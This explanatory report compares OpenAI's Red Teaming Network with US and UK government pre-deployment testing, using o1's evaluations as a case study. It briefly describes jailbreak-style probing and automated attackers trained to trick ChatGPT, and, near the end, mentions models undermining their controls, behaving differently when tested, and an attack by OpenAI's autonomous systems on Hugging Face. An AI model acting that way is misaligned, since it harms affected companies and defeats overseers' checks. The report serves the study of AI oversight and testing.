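# The OpenAI Red Teaming Network and government pre-deployment testing compared

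## What the two arrangements are

Pre-deployment testing is the testing of an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, does much of this testing itself, but outsiders also take part. Some are individual experts whom OpenAI picks, briefs and pays. In September 2023, it began gathering these experts into a pool called the OpenAI Red Teaming Network. Others work for governments. The United States and the United Kingdom each announced a public institute in November 2023 to examine advanced AI models, and OpenAI voluntarily gives both institutes early access to its models. The same model can undergo both kinds of testing before release.

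### Red teaming and capability evaluation

Red teaming is the structured probing of an AI system, by people or by software, to find harmful outputs, capabilities or weaknesses. For example, a chemist might try to get a model to give the recipe for a toxic compound, rewording the request after each refusal and noting what finally works. Red teaming doesn't have to involve an attacker. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) also includes ordinary requests that lead to harmful answers, and gives the example of testing an image-reading version of GPT-4 for people with low vision.

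A capability evaluation is a fixed set of tasks, scored by a stated rule, that measures what a model can do. A recent example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the US institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it consists of 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Other evaluations measure how well people do tasks with a model's help. OpenAI randomly split biology experts and students into a group with internet access and a group that also had GPT-4, then compared their performance on tasks related to creating a biological threat. It found at most a mild advantage for the GPT-4 group, too small to be conclusive.

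Scores like these allow comparison between models, or against a baseline without AI, but red teaming does not. OpenAI acknowledged to NIST, the US standards agency, that red teaming on its own cannot show how likely a model is to produce a harmful output or how severe the harm would be, and that it covers many risks shallowly. Red teaming is useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to write a test for. Experts can then label the examples it finds to create an evaluation for later models.

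Developers have at least three reasons to let outsiders test an unreleased product: expertise, timing and credibility. OpenAI told NIST that no single organisation can easily hire world-class specialists in every subject that matters. If testers find a flaw before release, the developer can still change the model's training, the filters around it or the decision to launch a feature. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation" and a way to build trust. A specialist whom the developer hires for a week can supply expertise as well as anyone, but a government tester should be better placed to provide credibility.

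### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

The network grew out of separate rounds of recruitment, in which OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022 and later its language model GPT-4. When OpenAI announced the network, it presented a standing pool of experts as an improvement on "one-off engagements and selection processes prior to major model deployments". OpenAI could now call on people it already knew, and do so at several stages of a model's development.

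The call for applications gave a partial list of 26 fields, which included chemistry, biology and cybersecurity as well as anthropology, child safety, education, finance, law, linguistics and persuasion. Applicants needed demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a commitment to AI safety and no conflicts of interest. OpenAI also looked for people from varied backgrounds and regions who spoke more than one language. It did not require technical skill or earlier experience with AI.

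Joining the network did not guarantee any work. OpenAI selects members for each project according to fit, favours new perspectives in later rounds, and warned applicants not to expect to test every model. It pays members for their time on a project, under a confidentiality agreement, though the call for applications named no rate. The commitment could be as little as 5 to 10 hours a year, which is enough for a specialist to test a concern and write it up, but hardly enough to build and run a quantitative evaluation. Outside commissioned projects, members could discuss red teaming practice and findings with one another.

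OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company organises such work more generally. Staff first work out which threats matter most for the model and set initial priorities, which the outside testers may later refine or widen. OpenAI then assembles a group to suit those priorities and decides which version of the model it will test. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, while testing a later one shows whether the safeguards hold. OpenAI supplies the testing interface, the instructions and the format for reports. Afterwards it compares the troubling examples with its existing policies, decides whether it needs new ones, and turns good data into automated tests. The outside testers contribute attacks and expert judgement, and OpenAI makes most of the other decisions.

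In its founding call for the network, OpenAI described the work as "a complement to externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits". Unlike auditors, who check a developer against a standard that someone else has set, network members answer questions that OpenAI asks.

Applications closed on 1 December 2023, and OpenAI said it would consider later whether to reopen them. It is unclear how many people OpenAI admitted. It gave no figure in its call for applications or in its accounts of external testing from February 2024, November 2024 and November 2025. Only the February 2024 account mentions the network by name. The November 2025 account, OpenAI's main description of its outside testing, refers simply to "structured red teaming efforts" with external experts, though the company may well still draw on the people it recruited in 2023.

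Two other OpenAI practices are easy to confuse with the network. One is automated red teaming, in which software does the attacking. OpenAI described a method in which one model generates forbidden requests and a second model learns, by trial and reward, to trick ChatGPT into fulfilling them. The second model gets a higher reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones, because automated attackers tend to repeat a trick that works. The method produces far more attacks than people can, but someone with the right knowledge may still have to judge whether the resulting answer is dangerous.

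The other practice, "subject-matter expert probing", does use people. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks, OpenAI invited specialists to work through biological scenarios of their own devising. The specialists used a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one, and scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which it says stress-tests particular safeguards. Its February 2024 definition of red teaming was broader and also covered the search for harmful capabilities. OpenAI would probably now use the term "subject-matter expert probing" for some of the work it recruited the network to do in 2023.

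### The US and UK institutes

The US institute began as the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, announced it in November 2023, the month after President Biden's executive order on AI. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, dates the institute's formal establishment to February 2024. Its first task was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines to advance what NIST called the science of AI safety.

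In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and rewrote its remit, as set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The institute stayed inside NIST and continued to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, but its evaluations were now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, including searching them for hidden backdoors, and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so it now both tests American models and promotes them. In March, NIST (2026) listed the institute's focus areas as the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection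 from adversaries. Testing before release was part of the remit but did not have its own heading.

The institute took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The institute's new name uses the same term, and by late October FedScoop was describing the institute as recently renamed. Its remit on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word that of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

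The institute is small for its many duties. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also struggled to keep a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director.

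The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no power to block a release. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it to focus on threats such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias and free speech. This brought its remit closer to the one the US government adopted four months later.

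Its staff do more than run scored tests. In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that both institutes had been working with them on their safeguards. Whittaker describes this as government red teaming in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, and quotes the UK institute as aiming to help governments better understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen "the security of their systems". The second aim is close to what OpenAI wants from its network. Governments and network members can therefore red-team the same safeguards, and they differ mainly in whom they work for.

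### The August 2024 memorandum

The US institute's access to OpenAI's models began with a memorandum of understanding announced on 29 August 2024. The institute signed a separate one with Anthropic at the same time. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* is the public account of the terms, since the memorandum is unpublished. The institute was to receive OpenAI's major new models before and after their release. The two would jointly research ways to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and ways to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with the UK institute to give OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements.

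Jackson noted that the memorandum has no legal force, which OpenAI had its own reasons to prefer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. Jackson interpreted this as an indirect criticism of SB-1047, a California bill that carried penalties. Both houses of the state's legislature had just passed the bill, and it needed only the governor's approval. By June 2026, the US side had renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

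### What the UK's access rests on

The US institute signed the August 2024 agreement with OpenAI. The UK institute was not a party to it, and its role in the feedback gave it no right of its own to access OpenAI's models. Its access has a looser basis that developed over several years.

At the Bletchley summit, governments accepted a role in testing the next generation of AI models. In April 2024 the US and UK agreed to develop such tests together, in a partnership that allowed their two institutes to share results. MeriTalk reported that the UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic, before its launch in June 2024 and shared the findings with the US institute. The US institute signed its first agreement with a developer two months later.

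OpenAI's own memorandum with the UK government came later. Altman and the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed it on 21 July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Most of it concerns economic growth. On testing, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* provides only that the parties may expand the "existing partnership" between OpenAI and the UK institute, for instance by sharing more technical information. OpenAI was already giving the institute its most advanced models to evaluate, according to TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China*. The memorandum therefore did not create that access. It is expressly voluntary and not legally binding.

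None of these published commitments legally requires OpenAI to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The UK institute's access to American models therefore depends on whether the developers are willing to share them and, in practice, on whether the US government objects.

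| | Who runs it | Who does the testing | Who funds it | What the testers look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Teaming Network | OpenAI | Outside experts whom OpenAI selects for each project | OpenAI | Harmful outputs, capabilities and weak safeguards, across many fields |
| US institute | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Government staff, working with other agencies | US government, $10 million a year | National security risks, chiefly cyber, biological and chemical |
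| UK institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government staff | UK government, about eight times the US sum | Serious security risks and weaknesses in safeguards |

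## One model tested both ways: o1 in late 2024

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. It was one of the company's early reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering. Members of the network and staff of both government institutes tested it in the weeks before the release, so its testing shows how the two methods differ in practice. Models have improved so much since then that the scores are now out of date.

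### The network's blind comparison

A system card is a developer's own report on a model's safety testing. In the card for o1, OpenAI (2024) describes asking members of the network to compare o1 with the older GPT-4o. Members held conversations in an interface that showed both models' replies side by side without naming either model. OpenAI set no list of questions and asked members to explore whatever risks their own expertise suggested. For each conversation, members marked one model as less safe, called it a tie or chose "unknown". OpenAI counted only the conversations in which a member had judged at least one response unsafe.

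Members rated o1 as safer in 59.75% of these conversations and GPT-4o as safer in 28.48%, with ties in the remaining 11.76%. Because of the filter, the percentages don't show how often either model gave an unsafe answer. They could be the same whether the models did so in one conversation in a thousand or one in two.

OpenAI also reported an effect size, a Cohen's h of 0.319. Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

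h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so 0.319 would be fairly small. But the two published shares give 1.767 − 1.126 = 0.641, about twice OpenAI's figure. OpenAI does not show its calculation, but it may have split the ties evenly, which gives o1 65.6%, and compared that with the 50% expected if members had no preference. That gives 0.318, close to the published value.

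OpenAI does not say how many members took part or how many conversations it counted. It thanks 45 individual red teamers by name but does not say which of them made this comparison. If the percentages come from simple counts, the smallest total that fits all three is 323 conversations, split 193, 92 and 38. With that total, the margin of error on o1's share would be about 5 points, or more if a few members supplied many of the conversations.

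OpenAI reported a later comparison more fully, in GPT-5's system card of August 2025. Twenty-five testers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and security compared GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3, and rated GPT-5 as safer 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 63.7% to 66.5%). OpenAI also gave a Cohen's h of 0.61, which, unlike the 0.319 for o1, follows from the two models' shares. Comparing the two values would wrongly suggest that GPT-5 won by a much wider margin than o1 did.

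OpenAI identified four reasons why members sometimes found o1 less safe than GPT-4o, and these are more informative than the percentages. o1 gave more detail by default, which made its answers worse when the question was about something dangerous or illegal. It also engaged more deeply with requests for risky advice. When asked how to attach a rope for rock climbing, GPT-4o tended to give general advice while o1 explained the technique, which a climber might then rely on too much. Some of o1's refusals were curt and left out the explanations and sources of help that GPT-4o offered. Finally, OpenAI's own policies sometimes made o1's answers worse. On some health questions, o1 tended to avoid attributing traits to people, even when doing so would have made the answer better informed.

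The first two complaints are that o1 was too helpful, and the last two are that it was too unhelpful. A test that only counted refusals would have scored a curt refusal as a success.

It is unclear which version of o1 the network's members tested. OpenAI gave its red teamers several snapshots (versions saved at different stages of training) between October and early December. After the release, an OpenAI employee wrote that the company had run some of the other tests in the o1 system card on an earlier snapshot that followed instructions less well than the final model. The blogger thezvi quoted these remarks in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and could not tell whether the network had tested the full o1. The later *o3-mini system card* does specify that the red teaming used a near-final snapshot.

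Gray Swan, Apollo Research and METR also tested o1 before its release, but they are third-party assessors that belong neither to the network nor to a government.

### How the institutes ran their tests

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested o1 using prepared tasks. Each institute ran its own tests and helped interpret the other's, according to their joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tests covered cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. The institutes compared o1 with four models that were already public: GPT-4o, o1-preview (an early release of o1) and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

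For many of the tasks, the institutes ran o1 as an agent, which means it could use software tools and take a series of steps towards a goal. At each step, the testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with a command, which the software ran in a sealed-off virtual computer before adding the result to the record. This repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps. For hacking tasks, the tools included a Linux command line, a Python interpreter and Ghidra, a program for taking compiled software apart.

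A capable model can fail in such a loop for trivial reasons, such as writing a command in a format the software cannot run. The version of o1 that the institutes received had this problem, so they spent part of their limited time trying to fix it. They first ran a separate "development set" of tasks, read the results by hand, and adjusted the prompts and the virtual computers. Then they ran the full tests, found remaining faults, went back to the development set to reduce them, and ran the full tests again. The institutes argue that this makes the results more realistic, since ordinary users also have time to learn how to get the most from a model.

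On many tasks, the institutes counted a model as successful if at least one of ten attempts worked, a measure they call Pass@10. Pass@1 is the average success rate for a single attempt. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Pass@10 suits hacking because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. It would be a poor measure for a task where the first mistake can do serious harm or where nobody can check the answer.

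The table gives the main agent results. The best reference model is whichever of the comparison models scored highest on that test.

| Test | Institute | Measure | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking tasks | US | Pass@10 | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks, technical non-expert level | UK | Pass@10 | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks, apprentice level | UK | Pass@10 | 46% or 36% | 46% |
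| MLAgentBench, 9 machine learning tasks | US | Average improvement, where 100% is the best human result | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | Pass@1 | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning | UK | Pass@1 | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning | UK | Pass@1 | 57% | 58% |

### Cybersecurity results

Cybench is a public collection of 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each challenge, the competitor has to break into a program or crack a cipher to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The US institute gave every model ten attempts per challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 18 challenges, 13 of them in all ten attempts. It solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

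The institutes treat the 40 challenges as a sample of all the similar challenges they might have used, so o1's lead of 45% to 35% is subject to sampling error. To estimate that error, they calculate a standard error for each score. Each challenge counts as 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it didn't, so when the share of successes is p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The institutes divide this by √(N − 1), where N is the number of challenges. The result is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.08, or 8 points, for o1, and 7.6 points for a model that scored 35%. The range within one standard error is 37% to 53% for o1 and about 27% to 43% for the other model, so the two overlap. If the models had faced separate sets of challenges, the standard error of the gap would be √(8.0² + 7.6²) ≈ 11 points, which is more than the 10-point gap.

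The models all faced the same 40 challenges, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Two reference models scored 35%, and o1 solved every challenge that each of them solved, plus four more. If o1 and one of these models were equally good, and each was equally likely to be the one that solved any of the four extra challenges, there would be a 1 in 8 chance that the same model solved all four. The result therefore favours o1, but it rests on very few challenges. The institutes add that their error bars leave out the effect of the agent's design, and a different design could have changed the scores.

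OpenAI's own staff ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reported that, with 12 attempts at each task, o1 solved 13% of its professional-level hacking challenges and o1-preview solved 16%. The staff used a different set of challenges, and they may have tested one of the weaker snapshots that the employee mentioned. OpenAI still based its low rating of o1's cyber risk partly on these results, and the US institute's test gave the company a second, outside measurement.

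As well as scoring the models, the US institute had cyber specialists read the transcripts of their attempts. These specialists came from the institute itself, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses might mean for real attacks. OpenAI seeks this kind of expert judgement from the network, but the institute's reviewers applied it to a fixed set of tasks and came from agencies that deal with real attacks.

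The UK institute used 47 challenges, 15 from a public student competition and 32 written privately by its staff and outside specialists. Private challenges can be closer to plausible misuse, and a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. Reviewers graded each challenge by the skill it required. The levels ranged from technical non-expert (such as a software engineer without security training) through apprentice (one to three years in the field) to expert. Most challenges were at the two lowest levels and only two were at expert level, so the test could show little about what o1 might add to a skilled attacker's work.

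The institutes published two different figures for o1 on apprentice-level challenges. In the technical report's summary, o1 solved 46%, the same as the best reference model, but in the results section it solved 36%, ten points behind. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the shorter account on NIST's website, also gives 36%. Solving 6 of the 13 challenges at this level would give 46%, while no whole number out of 13 gives 36%. o1 also scored 36% on apprentice-level tasks in finding vulnerabilities, so somebody may have copied that figure into the wrong place. With only 13 challenges, the standard error is about 14 points, so neither figure shows a clear difference between o1 and the best reference model.

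### Biology and software results

For biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Its creators had given the questions to human experts, whose scores provide a baseline. OpenAI thanks two of those creators, Andrew White and Michaela Hinks, as individual red teamers in its system card. Experts in a field this specialised can easily contribute to both kinds of testing.

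The institute used five of the eight question sets. Without tools, o1 matched the experts only on reading tables from research papers. The experts could use software for questions on DNA and protein sequences and on cloning, so the institute repeated those two sets with a Python interpreter and biology packages. With these tools, o1 improved markedly on sequences and approached the expert level. The tools helped only slightly on the cloning set, which has just 33 questions, but o1 reached the expert level there when the institute asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer.

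The institute also checked whether the multiple-choice format inflated the models' scores. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one, and scores generally fell. Some of the errors were tiny, such as a length of 380 where the correct answer was 379. An answer like that has to be scored as wrong, though a biologist might consider it nearly right. The UK institute also tested o1 on biology but did not publish its findings.

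The US institute tested software skills with MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a machine learning system, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. o1's average score was almost the same as the best reference model's. When the institute counted only the best of ten attempts, o1 scored 81% and o1-preview 78%, again too close to tell apart.

The UK institute used 14 families of tasks by its own count, more than half of them adapted from METR. o1 trailed on software engineering and roughly tied on the rest on average, but some individual results differed widely. In one exercise, the agent had to use tools that might be faulty and notice when they were. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and o1-preview in 73%. This version of o1 had trouble with tools, so the gap is weak evidence that o1 was generally worse at spotting errors.

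### The limits the institutes stated

US AISI and UK AISI warned that they had access for only a short time and spent far less on each task than it would cost to have a person do it, so a determined user might get more out of the model. They also warned that the early version's faulty tool calling may have lowered its scores, even after the repairs. The results are therefore more useful as a minimum estimate of o1's abilities, since a low score may only mean that the testers hadn't found the right way to ask.

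The version they tested also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. This matters less for measuring ability, since testers learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses to try. But it means the scores can't be used to judge how the released o1 would have responded to someone with bad intentions.

The institutes did not judge whether o1 was safe or fit for release. They described their findings as preliminary and partial, and said that estimating the size and likelihood of a risk would also require other evidence. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, said in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence, and that some of the necessary experiments could only take place inside the companies.

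### What each method could find

The network's comparison mostly covered what o1 would say and how it would say it, while the institutes tested what it could do. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions gets useful help only if the model does not refuse and is able to answer correctly, and neither exercise measured the two together. Network members noticed that o1 gave more detail in answer to dangerous questions, but the published comparison does not show whether the detail was correct. LAB-Bench checks whether answers are correct, but its questions are ordinary research problems that a model has no reason to refuse. According to TIME, the UK institute's testers similarly tended to ask about a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one, assuming that skill with one carries over to the other.

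The institutes would probably never have found the problem with the climbing advice, because nobody had written a test for it and it has no set answer to score, as a capture-the-flag challenge does. They would probably have missed the curt refusals too, which were noticed only because someone with some idea of what a good refusal looks like read two of them side by side. But the members' freedom to choose their own questions also makes the exercise hard to repeat. Another group would have asked different questions, and OpenAI could not run the same conversations on its next model and expect a comparable score.

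The network's members could hardly have discovered through conversation that o1 would solve three cryptography challenges that the other models did not. Discovering it required a virtual computer, ten attempts per challenge and staff to keep the loop working. Because the challenges and the scoring rule were fixed, the US institute could also compare o1 with four other models and human competitors, and calculate how much of its lead might be due to chance.

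The UK institute acknowledged in the joint report that its automated tests were fast but limited in showing how real attackers would use a model, and especially weak for skills such as tricking people into giving up passwords. It planned to add studies of how much a model helps human users and more open-ended probing by experts, which would bring its work closer to the network's.

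## How independent the testers are and what they can see

OpenAI supplied o1 to both groups of testers and chose which versions they received. The institutes therefore depended on the company, even though it had no say in whom they hired. Testers can be independent in some respects but not others. Their independence depends on who picks them, who pays them, who decides what they test, who can end their access and whom they answer to.

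### Control over the network

OpenAI selects and pays the members of its Red Teaming Network, sets the priorities for each project and receives the findings under a confidentiality agreement. It can also stop calling on a member.

Specialists who want OpenAI to ask them back have a reason to report faults that it can easily fix, and less reason to argue that it should delay a release. This can affect the results even if OpenAI never punishes anyone. OpenAI can also avoid an unwelcome finding about a risk by never commissioning a test of it.

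The fact that OpenAI pays network members is, alone, a weaker objection to their independence. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but a regulator can punish those accountants for bad audits. Network members don't answer to any outside body.

One advantage of the network is that OpenAI can consult people and examine problems that the institutes don't. The network was open to specialists in fields such as child safety, education and law, while both institutes now concentrate on security. OpenAI also gave its red teamers several snapshots of o1, so they could report some problems before OpenAI had finished the model.

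A company that wants its product to work has good reason to hire people to find the product's faults. That reason is weaker when acting on a finding would be expensive, for example because it would delay a launch. The Red Teaming Network is a sensible way for OpenAI to find faults, but outsiders have little reason to treat its results as proof that a model is safe.

### Control over the institutes

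OpenAI does not choose, pay or manage the government testers. They wrote or selected their own tests for o1, and they keep their jobs even if the company dislikes the results.

Governments can also bring in people whom OpenAI could not easily hire. Staff from across the US government may take part in CAISI's evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. These people may know from classified work which steps in building a weapon are hard, and so be able to judge whether a model's advice would help.

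The institutes' weak point is that OpenAI gives them access voluntarily and can withdraw it. An institute that published a damaging report might receive the next model late or not at all, so it has its own reason to stay on good terms with the company. The US institute is also the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, according to NIST. Its officials may find it awkward to embarrass companies they are supposed to help and to defend against foreign regulation.

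Government testers also answer to politicians. In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing its sources, reported that the US institute's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the story, officials had recently been asked to report there, although the institute is an independent division of the Commerce Department. The arrangement makes political interference easier and, because it is informal, leaves less of a record of it, though the story doesn't show that anyone has changed a test result.

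### What access consists of

Independent testers may learn less than dependent ones if they have much less access. Access depends on how much time testers have, which version of the model they get, whether its safeguards are on, and what the company tells them about how it trains and uses the model.

A short testing period limits how thoroughly testers can probe a model, as the institutes found with o1. A network member who works only a few hours a year has even less time, though many members together can test a lot.

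The version of the model that testers receive affects what they can find and what the developer can still do about it. An early snapshot leaves time to change the training but may lack abilities that the final model has. A near-final version is closer to what the public will use, but a serious problem found then is harder to fix without delaying the release. Testers who get both can check whether an earlier problem has gone away.

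OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had given third-party assessors both early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. In the same answer, it named the US and UK institutes among its outside testers but did not make clear whether they had received both.

Refusals hide what a model can do, so testers need a version without safeguards to measure its abilities. They also need a version with safeguards to see how easily the public could reach those abilities.

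Testers who can only send messages and read replies also learn little about why a model behaves as it does or what the company does with it before release. The third-party assessor METR had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating developers shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR then wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public details could appear in the public report.

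### The US agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. NIST said these built on earlier partnerships, which the two sides had renegotiated to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name OpenAI, but a spokesperson said the 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. This statement is the public evidence that OpenAI has a new MOU.

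By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of unreleased advanced models. NIST added that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments.

Classified testing lets officials compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's network would struggle to do this, because even a member with a security clearance can't use secrets in a test that OpenAI runs. But few outsiders can check the officials' work.

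NIST was describing the agreements as a group, so its announcement doesn't show whether OpenAI's memorandum contains all these terms or how often OpenAI supplies a model without safeguards.

### The voluntary framework for cyber tests

The White House finalised a separate framework in August 2026 for testing whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump had required it in an executive order of 2 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that officials met the order's deadline and had begun discussing next steps. They finished the framework a few weeks after AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

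The government testing is meant to measure a model's offensive abilities before it is widely released. The government invites developers to take part but cannot compel them, so OpenAI can refuse under the framework, just as it can under the memorandum.

As of 10 September, the White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check which tests it contained, what result would count as dangerous or what would happen next. Publishing the framework might have made government testing more independent by fixing some of these points in advance, instead of leaving officials and companies to settle them in private.

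### The White House and the British testers

In September 2026, the UK institute's access came under pressure from a White House request, not from OpenAI. Politico reported on 24 September that the British testers were to wait until the US had reviewed the new models. According to Deccan Chronicle, Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

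The timing was awkward for the UK institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, points out that two days before the report, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5. Once a company has released a model, British testers can presumably use it like any other customer, but customers do not get a version without safeguards, and it is too late for a finding to change the product before release.

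The evidence for the request is fairly good, but little of it is on the record. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg the next day. The senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic and OpenAI each declined to comment to one of the two outlets, and the White House did not reply to either.

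The evidence about Anthropic's conduct is firmer than the evidence about OpenAI's. Anthropic did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK institute, and said publicly that the model was available only to certain US organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to the model. These reports do not establish whether OpenAI withheld anything.

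The evidence for the reversal reported in October is thinner. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and said that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reuters described the change more cautiously, saying that the companies could now share models without going against the administration. This permission does not oblige them to share. The Straits Times reported that Reuters had asked Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment but received no immediate reply.

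The White House had a security argument. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the US government may want to fix its own systems before others learn what the model can do. But the UK is a close ally, and its institute had worked with the American one on testing since 2024. The same argument could justify delaying tests by any foreign government.

This episode weakens the idea that government testers are simply more independent than those a company hires. The UK institute did not rely on OpenAI for money or staff, yet it could lose access because of a US government decision. No foreign government has that power over the US institute, but the institute belongs to the administration that made the request. Having two institutes gives some protection against either government's political aims, provided both can see the model.

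### Assessors inside OpenAI

A third form of outside testing began in November 2026, and it gives testers much more inside information. Its supporters argue that testing a finished model just before release comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't see by questioning the model. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

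Apollo argues that such late tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of assessment itself and so has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument does point to a real gap in the testing of o1, since neither the network's comparison nor the institutes' scores covered how OpenAI used the model internally.

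In September, after details of the attack emerged, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot. They focus on alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) and on safeguards during training and internal use.

| Assessor | What it examines | Working arrangements |
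|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor training and find faults | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |
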